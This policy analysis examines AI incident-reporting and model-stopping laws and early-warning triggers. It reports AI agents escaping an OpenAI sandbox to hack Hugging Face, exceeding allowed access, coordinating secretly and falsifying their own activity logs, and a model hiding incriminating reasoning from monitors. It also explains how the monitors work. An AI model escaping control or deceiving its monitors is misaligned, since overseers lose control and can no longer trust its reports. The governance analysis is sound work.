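The EU's statutory definition and most of SB 53's list don't cover events that could have killed people but didn't. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, still a working draft, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) looked for a duty to report such events in 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, Britain, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya. They counted rules up to July 30, 2026, and left out the United States and China because they were studying places that host no frontier developer.

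None of the 20 has a binding duty to report a near miss. Eight have no duty at all to report serious incidents from general-purpose AI. Across the others, the survey found 27 provisions on incident reporting. Nineteen of these set no consequence for failing to report, and only six set a definite deadline. Outside the EU, no company that builds a model has a binding duty to report serious AI incidents.

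Two non-binding documents cover harm that has not yet happened. South Korea's guidelines for the financial sector call for an immediate report when an AI incident that could grow into a systemic risk "has occurred or may occur". That is a low threshold, but it applies only to financial companies. The EU's Code of Practice defines a near miss but leaves the developer to judge whether there are reasonable grounds to believe that the near miss has materially undermined the developer's case for the model's safety. Even if there are, the AI Office will probably first hear of the near miss through an update to the developer's safety documents.

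Schwab and colleagues use the term "detection asymmetry", taken from Gomez and colleagues, for this arrangement, in which the developer sees the problem first and decides whether to tell anyone else.

Many countries rely on older reporting systems for data breaches, suspicious payments or computer failures to cover AI incidents. Regulators already run these systems, but the triggers are designed for those older problems. An AI incident that leaks no personal data, interrupts no service and involves no suspicious payment may not have to be reported to anyone, however dangerous it was.

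The survey can't settle the question for California, but Gomez and colleagues compared SB 53 with the EU Act and, according to a summary by Schwab and colleagues, found no duty to report near misses in either. They also found no way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report. SB 53's deception category is a partial exception to the first finding. A model that hides its actions from its developer is a precursor in the sense used earlier, and reporting it is mandatory. But the category doesn't cover a model that comes close to causing a disaster in full view of its developer.

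Other industries routinely collect data on near misses. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes that international banking rules use such data in managing operational risk, and aviation also has near-miss duties. At least one assessment of national AI policy, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), now gives separate scores for covering near misses and for having a legal duty to report. There is also plenty of such data to collect on AI. According to Schwab and colleagues, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, disclosed 19 cases in July 2026 in which AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. The 19 cases came from only ten test runs.

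### The Hugging Face break-in

The first large test of SB 53's list came in the same month. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability in a test environment with no direct route to the internet. A large group of agents left that environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and data. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to July 11–13.

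KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and disclosed it on July 16, before anybody had connected it with OpenAI. OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely source on July 20 and announced this within days. Mission Local's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a message board and used it to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

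On August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the event "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

He was clearly right about three of the four categories. Nobody has reported that the agents stole OpenAI's weights, and nobody was known to have died or been injured, so the incident wasn't a reportable theft. It caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so it wasn't a catastrophe. It was a loss of control in any ordinary sense, but a loss of control without an injury isn't reportable.

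The deception category is much harder to dismiss. According to Mission Local, the independent investigators METR and Redwood Research reported in late August that the agents had left one another secret messages and falsified parts of their own activity logs. Falsifying a log that the developer uses for monitoring looks like a deceptive technique to subvert monitoring. The report appeared more than two weeks after Snow testified, so the legislators who heard him didn't have this evidence, although OpenAI may have.

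The statute's exception covers only deception, and only during an evaluation designed to elicit it. That is narrower than KQED's description, which was that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI could argue that the exception applies because a hacking test invites agents to cover their tracks. The stronger argument is that it doesn't apply, because OpenAI was testing attacks on targets it had chosen, and its own monitoring wasn't one of them.

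The other condition is materially increased catastrophic risk. SB 53 lists an unsupervised cyberattack and an escape from the developer's control among the ways a catastrophe could happen, and in this incident hundreds of agents did both at once. But Hugging Face stopped the attack by itself, and a break-in at one software company is far less serious than 50 deaths. A reasonable official could decide this either way. The Office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable", which is true but doesn't answer the question about the logs.

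The result would have been different under several of the other rules.

| Rule | Was the break-in reportable? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | Probably | It had no added-risk test for deception, and Hugging Face's losses might have counted as damage from loss of control |
| SB 1047 | Probably | The agents acted without a user's request and controls failed, but somebody had to show an increased risk of critical harm |
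| RAISE, first text | Probably | As for SB 1047 |
| RAISE, final text | As doubtful as under SB 53 | Same definition |
| EU AI Act | Unclear | It depends on what the agents took or damaged |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, on its face | It lists cyberattacks among serious cybersecurity breaches |

The break-in caused no death and probably no irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, either of which would count as a serious incident under the EU Act. If the agents took customers' personal data, that might have breached obligations that protect fundamental rights, but nobody knew whether they had when KQED published its article. The cost to Hugging Face could also amount to serious harm to property. OpenAI has signed the Code of Practice, so the Code's five-day deadline is the most relevant, and it would have expired on July 25. However, the Act exempts research and testing on models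 that aren't yet on the market. One of the models involved was pre-release, but another was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI didn't describe that way.

A legal duty wouldn't necessarily have made this disclosure faster. A 15-day deadline counted from July 20 would have fallen on August 4, well after OpenAI had spoken publicly. But voluntary disclosure depends on the company. In early September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a May incident that it had not disclosed, in which agents had hijacked a German website. OpenAI also limited what the outside investigators could study. They covered only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, and they agreed not to assess how well its safeguards had worked. If a duty to report deception had clearly applied to that irregular activity, the state might have had a warning before the attack, although the available accounts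 don't establish how serious the activity looked in May.

### Proposals to widen the duty

Senator Wiener told KQED soon after the break-in that he still considered SB 53 strong, but by September he was telling Mission Local that the incident "would have been covered by SB 1047". Both SB 1047 and his own July 2025 draft of SB 53 would probably have covered it, so the gap comes at least as much from the September 2025 amendments to SB 53 as from Newsom's veto of SB 1047.

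Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". But the Act's annual review of definitions doesn't cover the term "critical safety incident", so the legislature would have to change that definition itself. Bauer-Kahan raised a more basic problem at the August hearing when she said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Congressman Ro Khanna, who had urged Newsom to veto the earlier bill, SB 1047, still says that regulation belongs at the federal level.

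OpenAI, whose leaders had opposed SB 1047, published its own proposal on August 21. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, calls it the first request by a major AI company for changes to SB 53. OpenAI wants developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, this means conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information. OpenAI also wants stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development.

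The word "could" would make this an early-warning trigger, since no deaths, injuries or set dollar amount of damage would be required. The definition closely fits the Hugging Face break-in but may be too narrow. It would exclude a model that escapes its test environment and moves through its developer's own network, because that threatens no third party's secrets. It might also exclude an agent that disables another company's machines without touching confidential data. The proposal, as Engadget quotes it, also requires monitoring but doesn't mention a report to the state. Unless the amendment adds a reporting requirement, a developer could detect an incident and fix the fault without disclosing the incident.

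The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, published a longer assessment, *Trust but Verify*, on November 10. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend SB 53's basic approach, in which companies design their own safety practices and government bodies check their claims. They expect incidents like the summer's to become more frequent and more serious, and they recommend that California ensure "sufficient information on serious incidents is reported to the government". They also say that how officials sort incoming incident reports is one of the early decisions that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years. One member of their writing group has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which will have to sort those reports.

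The legislature does not appear to have amended SB 53's incident definition since OpenAI's proposal. Its session ended on August 31, ten days after the proposal, which left little time for a bill. The next session begins in December.

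## When a government may stop a model

A stop order halts a model's release, operation or internal use. A mistaken order can cost the developer billions of dollars and force hospitals and banks that rely on the model to find a replacement, so officials need better evidence to issue one than an incident report requires. But they can't wait for people to die, because the order is meant to prevent deaths. Stop orders therefore need their own trigger, which SB 53 doesn't contain.

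The US government has already stopped two models without such a trigger. In June 2026 it placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The controls concerned foreign users, but American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* explains that Anthropic cut off all users to avoid the risk of a violation. Access ended on June 12, the government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day (The News International, *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*).

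Export-control law exists mainly to keep sensitive goods and know-how away from foreign rivals. Officials who use it don't have to show that a model could kill 50 people, or that any danger is close. The main US statute also exempts most of these decisions from ordinary court review. The lack of these checks makes the power quick to use and easy to abuse. The Trump administration had banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February, so the company had reason to worry that a future stop might be a punishment, although these accounts don't establish that the June controls were one. Zvi Mowshowitz, on his blog thezvi, supports a power to halt models quickly but calls the June action "terrible" and "ad hoc". He would prefer a formal procedure that a company could promptly challenge in court.

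### The AEGIS draft

On October 16, Politico published a draft federal bill, the AEGIS Act, that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model only if it posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of killing or seriously injuring over 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model that evades its developer's control.

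Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would start the process by periodically examining each developer and its models. The developer could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator who found an "imminent enumerated risk", meaning an imminent risk from one of the listed causes, would have 72 hours after completing the assessment to tell the department.

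To stop the model after that notice, Commerce would still have to petition the federal district court in Washington, D.C. No other federal agency could suspend the model. Shakeel Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that Commerce would have to make a detailed case separate from the evaluator's. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, users and the public.

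### Do 50 people have to die first?

Under Anthropic's draft bill, a judge could stop a model that has never hurt anyone, because the test is the risk of harm. Some commentary suggests that the harm must already have happened. Mowshowitz writes of the thresholds that "without $1 billion in damages or 50 deaths, it would not trigger anything". Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the trigger correctly, but its observation that no recently disclosed incident has caused over $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths could lead a reader to think that past harm is the test.

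The threshold limits the government's power to block a model, but the duties to test models and report incidents would still apply. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) describes the threshold correctly but is too broad in concluding that the government couldn't "regulate" a model that might kill only a few people.

Even so, Commerce would have to prove a lot. Suppose a developer plans to release a model next Monday. An evaluator finds that the model can guide a biology student through making a dangerous virus, and that users can easily get around its safeguards. Experts estimate a one in 100 chance that somebody will use the model in the coming year for an attack that kills 10,000 people.

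The risk is foreseeable, because the evaluator has just described it. It involves a biological weapon, and 10,000 deaths is 200 times the harm figure. It is less clear whether the risk is imminent, because nobody knows of a plot and the most likely outcome is that no attack happens this year. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, whom Mowshowitz quotes, reads the draft as also requiring Commerce to show why no alternative would prevent the catastrophe. The developer would surely propose one, such as better safeguards within days.

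The harm figure barely affects this case. Commerce would face the same difficulties if Congress lowered it from 50 people to five. But the figure matters for smaller dangers. If a model were about to disable a hospital's computers and probably kill 20 patients, the draft wouldn't let a judge stop it, however strong the evidence.

### What "imminent" can mean

In everyday English, "imminent" means "about to happen." If a judge applied that meaning to the attack itself, Commerce would probably need evidence of a specific person planning a specific attack. The police could then arrest that person, and the power to stop a model would add little.

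American courts have read "imminent" more broadly in other laws. In *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996), a hazardous waste case, the Supreme Court accepted that a threat could be imminent if it was present now, even if people would feel its effects only later. For example, leaking barrels can endanger a town today even if the cancers they cause take 20 years to appear. On this reading, the virus model becomes an imminent danger on Monday, when anybody can start to use it.

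Under US workplace-safety law, a danger is imminent if it could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm immediately, or before ordinary enforcement could remove it. The Secretary of Labor can then ask a federal district court for an emergency order. This test suits AI well because it depends on whether a later order would still work. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can cut off access next month, but nobody can recall copies of published weights, so the last chance to act is before publication, even if an attack is years away.

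A bill could state in one sentence which of these meanings it uses, and that choice would affect more cases than changing the harm figure would.

### Deciding without deference

Judges usually defer somewhat to a regulator's technical decisions. They ask whether the agency considered the evidence and gave sensible reasons, not whether they would have reached the same conclusion. The AEGIS draft would instead have the judge decide the matter afresh.

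The evaluator's biologists might say the model gives an amateur real help, while the developer's biologists say the student in the test would have succeeded with a search engine. A deferential judge would probably uphold Commerce if the department had explained why it believed the evaluator. A judge who owes no deference has to decide which biologists are right. If that judge couldn't decide, Commerce would probably lose because it is the party asking for the order.

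Calvin objects that the draft requires the court to weigh the harm of stopping a model but not the harm of leaving it alone. The omission may matter less than he thinks, since a judge who has found an imminent risk of mass death is unlikely to ignore it. But it does favor the developer in close cases, because the developer can document its lost revenue precisely, while Commerce can only forecast the harm from the model.

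The events of June gave a serious reason to want an independent judge. A president who disliked an AI company could find an official willing to describe its models as dangerous. A judge who must examine the evidence himself is much harder to use this way. But a judge's review takes time, and Mowshowitz argues that a dangerous model should be taken down first and argued about afterward.

### The reception of the draft

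Mowshowitz quotes Ketan Ramakrishnan, who co-wrote the spending-based proposal discussed earlier, calling the bill "astonishingly bad." Hashim argues that the bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill, and that Anthropic's business interests seem to have outweighed its safety concerns. Mowshowitz also finds it weaker than Anthropic's own Advanced AI Framework, published in June. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), that framework would have let the government block or reverse deployments that fail safety tests. A failed test is a much easier trigger to meet than an imminent catastrophe.

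Calvin's most serious objection is that the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. The draft would override parts of state law, and he reads one provision as preventing state courts from suspending a model to avert a catastrophe. State courts can ordinarily order a defendant to stop harmful conduct without finding that 50 lives are at risk. Mowshowitz mentions that eight states suing OpenAI have asked for a court order barring further testing of advanced models until adequate safeguards exist. No court appears to have granted one, so the existing power may be weaker in practice than Calvin implies, but the draft would replace it with little.

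Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was kinder, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" and crediting Anthropic with proposing more than its competitors had. He still considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, mainly in its emergency power and in the limited rulemaking authority it gives Commerce. He added that someone who takes safety seriously might weaken both on purpose, because those are the powers a hostile president could most easily abuse. The journalist Kelsey Piper thought Anthropic was "terrified" of an executive branch that could make it stop at any moment. That explanation fits a report by the news outlet Punchbowl, whose unnamed sources said Anthropic had objected to giving Commerce an ongoing injunction power in a separate Senate bill (relayed in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*).

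Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics in a statement that Mowshowitz quotes. He said the threshold came "directly from existing standards in California law" and conceded that it was "still probably time to re-evaluate thresholds". He also accepted that the bar for blocking a model couldn't be so high that the government never used the power.

His account of the figure's origin is correct, but under SB 53 the figure determines which dangers a developer must plan for. The law doesn't require those dangers to be imminent, and it covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, which the published summaries of the AEGIS trigger omit. A higher bar is easier to justify for stopping a model than for requiring a safety plan, so the figure isn't obviously wrong here, but its use in California doesn't show that it is right.

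Cimino described the aim as letting Commerce ask a court to block a model with "dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards". That is a better trigger than the draft's. The virus model would meet it easily, because the evaluator could test for both without predicting when somebody would attack.

He also said the draft wouldn't replace export controls, although it bars other agencies from suspending a model. Both can be true, because an export control formally restricts who may receive a model and doesn't suspend it. If so, the draft would leave Anthropic exposed to another government stop like the one in June.

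### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), a U.S. House bill, gives the Commerce Secretary the power that the AEGIS draft reserves for a judge. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on July 23, 2026.

The bill's definition of catastrophic risk closely follows SB 53's, with the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion and the same requirement of a single incident. It adds cyber weapons to the list of weapons a model might help build, and it replaces SB 53's test of whether the model's assistance is expert-level with a test of whether that assistance is publicly available.

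The bill's reporting duty is much wider than California's. A developer must report unauthorised access to a model's weights or a loss of control within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has happened, even if nobody is hurt. The Hugging Face break-in would probably have counted as a loss of control. The LessWrong post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points out that three of the bill's four reporting triggers require no harm, but that the government can still act only on large events.

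The largest developers must also hire an evaluator that Commerce has licensed. The evaluator judges whether the developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it. If the evaluator decides that the developer has failed in a way that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary. The period starts with the evaluator's decision, so a developer can't gain time by prolonging the rest of the assessment, as it might under the AEGIS draft, which starts the period when the assessment is complete.

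The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is already a foreseeable and material *risk*, so a present one is any that exists today. Read literally, "imminent" adds almost nothing, and the Secretary could stop the virus model before Monday. A court might resist that reading, because other parts of the bill treat imminence as urgency. For example, the Secretary may skip advance notice only if the imminence of the risk leaves no time for it.

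An emergency stop would have two stages:

- A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination. It lasts at most 45 days. The developer has ten days to request a hearing before the Secretary or an officer the Secretary appoints, and the Secretary must then show "adequate evidence" for the order.
- A final order needs written findings. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it with new findings.

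The Secretary can stop a whole model or only one use of it, and can halt development and internal use as well as release. Anyone who violates an order faces civil penalties of up to $10 million a day, and up to ten years in prison if the violation is wilful.

Except for constitutional claims, no court can review a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one. A judge can then overturn the final order only under the usual deferential standard, if it is "arbitrary, capricious", an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. The June halt of Anthropic's models lasted 19 days, so an administration could repeat it under this bill and end it before any judge had looked at the evidence. The bill forbids every other official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. But an official who gave a different reason, such as keeping technology from a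 foreign rival, could argue that this ban didn't apply.

Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that supports the bill, wants the government to have ways to make companies fix weaknesses early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". If an evaluator finds a weakness that poses no imminent risk, the developer must explain how it will respond. The bill doesn't require the developer to fix the weakness, but Commerce could write rules that do.

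### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, would let the Homeland Security Secretary order a company to restrict or shut down a model, but only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on July 23.

Any of four events qualifies:

- The model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
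- It does something that its developer or operator didn't intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Only the second event has harm thresholds, which are roughly a fifth of the FRONTIER Act's casualty threshold and a tenth of its monetary threshold. The other three can justify stopping a model before anyone is hurt. The order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident, and it takes effect even if the company asks the Secretary to reconsider. The company can also challenge the order in a federal appeals court.

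None of the four events counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". This exclusion is clearly meant to protect researchers, who deliberately provoke bad behaviour in tests and shouldn't risk a shutdown for finding it. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, and the sponsors cited that break-in as an example of what the bill was for. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026) explains the mismatch by dating the text to July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Government lawyers could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. OpenAI could reply that "other structured testing" has no such limit.

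The bill is weakest against misuse. The evaluator's finding about the virus model comes from structured testing, so it can't justify a stop before release. After release, a terrorist might use the model without the model sabotaging or hiding anything. The government could argue that this is a loss-of-control scenario because the developer never intended such help. If that failed, ten people would have to die before the Secretary could act. The common complaint about the AEGIS draft applies more to this bill than to the draft itself.

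### The European Commission's power

The EU can restrict general-purpose models without applying a numerical harm threshold. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission may ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate". It may also ask for safeguards if its own evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. The AI Office can first discuss the problem with the developer and accept binding commitments instead. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026.

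A developer that refuses the Commission's request can face a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can challenge the Commission in the EU's courts, where general principles of EU law require the measure to be proportionate to the danger.

The Commission could probably act against the virus model on the evaluator's evidence, since Article 93 doesn't require an imminent attack. But its power to restrict or recall a model concerns the European market, so it wouldn't stop a company in California from running a dangerous model internally. The FRONTIER Act and the AEGIS draft would both allow American authorities to stop such internal use.

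| Power | Who decides | What they must find | Ordinary court review |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS draft | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | A foreseeable, imminent risk above the harm figure, from a listed cause | Before the stop |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary | A "present or impending" catastrophic risk | After a final order, which can come 45 days into the stop |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Secretary | A covered incident has occurred | After the order, if the company petitions within 60 days |
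| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | The restriction is necessary and appropriate | After the decision |
| US export controls | Federal officials | Nothing specific to AI | Very limited |

### Where the American bills stand

None of the three American proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026. The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that Obernolte hoped for a November hearing. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

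They would do so in a different Congress, since Democrats won both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects the new majorities to press for rules on frontier models but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain, because Republicans keep the White House. Democrats who want a strong power to stop models would therefore be giving it to President Trump's appointees until at least January 2029.

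## Triggers that act before harm

An early-warning trigger imposes a duty when a sign of danger appears, whether or not harm follows. Officials need such triggers if they want to stop a model before anyone dies. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also concerns future harm, but it sets the size of that harm and leaves each developer to identify the warning signs, so it isn't an early-warning trigger.

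A sign is only worth using if serious harm is more likely when it is present:

P(harm | sign) > P(harm | no sign)

It must also come early enough for people to do something about it:

lead time > time to detect + time to decide + time to act

Suppose a thief copies a model's weights and needs 30 days to turn them into an attack on hospitals. If the developer takes 10 days to notice the theft, officials take 15 days to agree on a response, and the hospitals take 10 days to patch their computers, the patching is finished five days too late.

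*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* sorts thresholds into developer-level (based on the company), cost-level (training compute), model-level (test results) and impact-level (the number of users). It advises against ordinary developer-level thresholds because a small company can build a powerful model (its example is China's DeepSeek), while a huge company in another industry may only be experimenting with AI.

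This typology was designed to determine which developers a law covers. It has no obvious place for events, such as a model's escape from a test environment, but events can also be early warning signs.

### Training compute

Training compute gives the earliest warning because a developer can estimate it before training begins. For a typical language model, a common approximation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

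The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. A model with 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and 17 trillion tokens (the fragments of text it learns from) needs just over 10²⁵ operations. California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10²⁶, as was the one in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later rescinded.

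Compute is a poor measure of danger, though. The California working group points out that models for images, sound and text use very different amounts of it, and that better training methods keep reducing the amount needed for a given ability. If that amount halved every year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 3 × 10²⁴ in five years, which is below both thresholds. Developers also increasingly improve results by letting models compute for longer when answering a question, which a count of training operations doesn't include.

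A developer can stay below a compute threshold through distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one. The small model may have much of the large model's ability for a fraction of the compute. A developer might do this without intending to evade the law, because small models are cheaper to run.

The EU partly remedies this by letting the Commission designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP on other grounds, including its test results, the size of its training dataset or its reach, for which one benchmark is 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A scientific panel can also alert the Commission to a model that doesn't meet the numerical criteria. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, go further and define frontier AI by its capabilities, with no compute figure. Their definition will stay useful for longer, but a developer can't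 tell from its compute budget whether the definition applies.

### Failed safeguards, near misses and trends

A safeguard failure gives a much later but far more specific warning. A model that breaks out of its test environment has shown that it can do so and that, at least in those conditions, it will. The lead time may be very short. The agents that attacked Hugging Face carried out thousands of actions within hours. A duty to notify a regulator can't stop an attack that fast, so the developer has to respond first.

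OpenAI has an internal trigger of this kind, which it described on August 18, 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Automated detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything worrying to more powerful AI investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Unlike most of the legal rules described so far, this trigger leads to action even when staff are unsure whether the danger is real. The monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it covers.

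A developer can game a trigger based on failures by looking for fewer of them. One with poor monitoring will record few escapes and may look safer than a careful competitor. Deliberate drills reduce this problem. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet from its sealed research systems. An escape in such a drill gives the same warning as a real one without putting anyone else's computers at risk.

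Near misses are usually good evidence of danger, but a company can describe one as routine or conceal it. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh found that fewer than 30 percent of the 24 countries they assessed had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

A trend across many small events can reveal a danger that no single event would. One suspicious action in thousands of coding tasks means little, but a rate that doubles in a month deserves attention. However, the measured rate depends on how well the events can be detected. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read.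 Better behaviour probably explains much of the drop in flags, since other tests also showed improvement, but better concealment would also reduce them.

### How a capability threshold works

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards become due. In the California typology it is a model-level threshold. Companies invented most of the existing ones, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows how they build them. For biological weapons the steps are roughly these:

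1. **Describe a path to severe harm.** Somebody with basic technical training wants to make a known pathogen. He has to choose it, acquire it, grow it, prepare it and release it.
2. **Name the ability that would open the path.** What he lacks is expert help, especially when laboratory work goes wrong. The dangerous ability is giving a novice meaningful help beyond what the tools of 2021 offered.
3. **Build a test.** Biologists write questions about the difficult stages, and the developer puts them to a version of the model that almost never refuses. A model that declines to answer would otherwise look ignorant.
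4. **Set an alert level.** OpenAI chooses in advance a score that indicates the model may have reached the threshold. A higher score can lead to slower and more expensive checks, such as laboratory studies or reviews by outside experts.
5. **Fix the safeguards due.** The developer decides which protections the model needs and at what stage.

The alert level should be below the level of real danger, because models improve between tests. Suppose a score of 80 out of 100 would mean real danger, models gain four points a month, the company tests every three months, and safeguards take two months to build. A sensible alert level would then be:

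80 − 4 × (3 + 2) = 60

Nobody knows these quantities so precisely, and companies rely heavily on judgement. Google DeepMind has used the same idea. In 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the company's alert threshold for help with cyberattacks but had not reached the critical level.

OpenAI's framework has two levels in each of three areas:

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps a novice make a known biological or chemical threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological one without human intervention |
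| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of relevant flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems, or plans and executes new kinds of attack from a single instruction |
| AI self-improvement | Is worth a capable mid-career engineering assistant to every OpenAI researcher | Fully automates AI research |
| What becomes due | Security controls and, for the two weapons-related areas, safeguards before release | Safeguards during development as well; development halts until OpenAI has specified them |

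Not every severity level gives an early warning. One sign of Critical self-improvement is an AI researcher better than any human, which a test might detect in advance. The other is several months of progress at five times the 2024 pace, by which time the acceleration would be well under way.

### The severity judgement behind the levels

Companies derive capability thresholds from judgements about the severity of harm. OpenAI includes a capability area only if it could lead to "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The harm must also be plausible, measurable, newly possible because of AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds are the levels of capability that would meaningfully raise the risk of such harm.

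The other two companies made similar judgements. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, focused on disasters that could cause thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework defined several of its critical levels by whether the model's help would cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". A company uses its severity threshold to choose what to test for, then acts when a model reaches the capability threshold.

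The levels of ability are less closely tied to the harm figures than they seem. OpenAI has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. It uses the much lower figures of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. (SB 53 also counts serious injuries, which OpenAI's summary omits.) Yet its second and third tiers for weapons and cyberattacks repeat High and Critical almost word for word. OpenAI cut the money figure by a factor of at least 100 and the casualty figure by a factor of at least 20 without changing the levels of ability.

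This makes some sense, because nobody can forecast a pathogen's death toll that precisely. A lower harm figure should still matter for lesser abilities, such as disabling one hospital's computers, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have added levels for those.

The law had more effect on the list of dangers. In 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework on the ground that it didn't meet the criteria (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). OpenAI's document for regulators includes harmful manipulation, which the EU's Code lists, but OpenAI calls its approach to that danger exploratory and sets no levels for it.

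### GPT-6 Astra

The most informative test of a capability threshold so far came in the summer of 2026, a few weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. Astra, which was not involved in the break-in, was an unreleased OpenAI model at the time.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| August 7 | Announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and paused internal work on the model that did not meet new security controls |
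| August 18 | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training of its latest models, with its largest planned run still on hold |
| August 28 | Restarted that large run |
| September 1 | Designated Astra its first Critical model |
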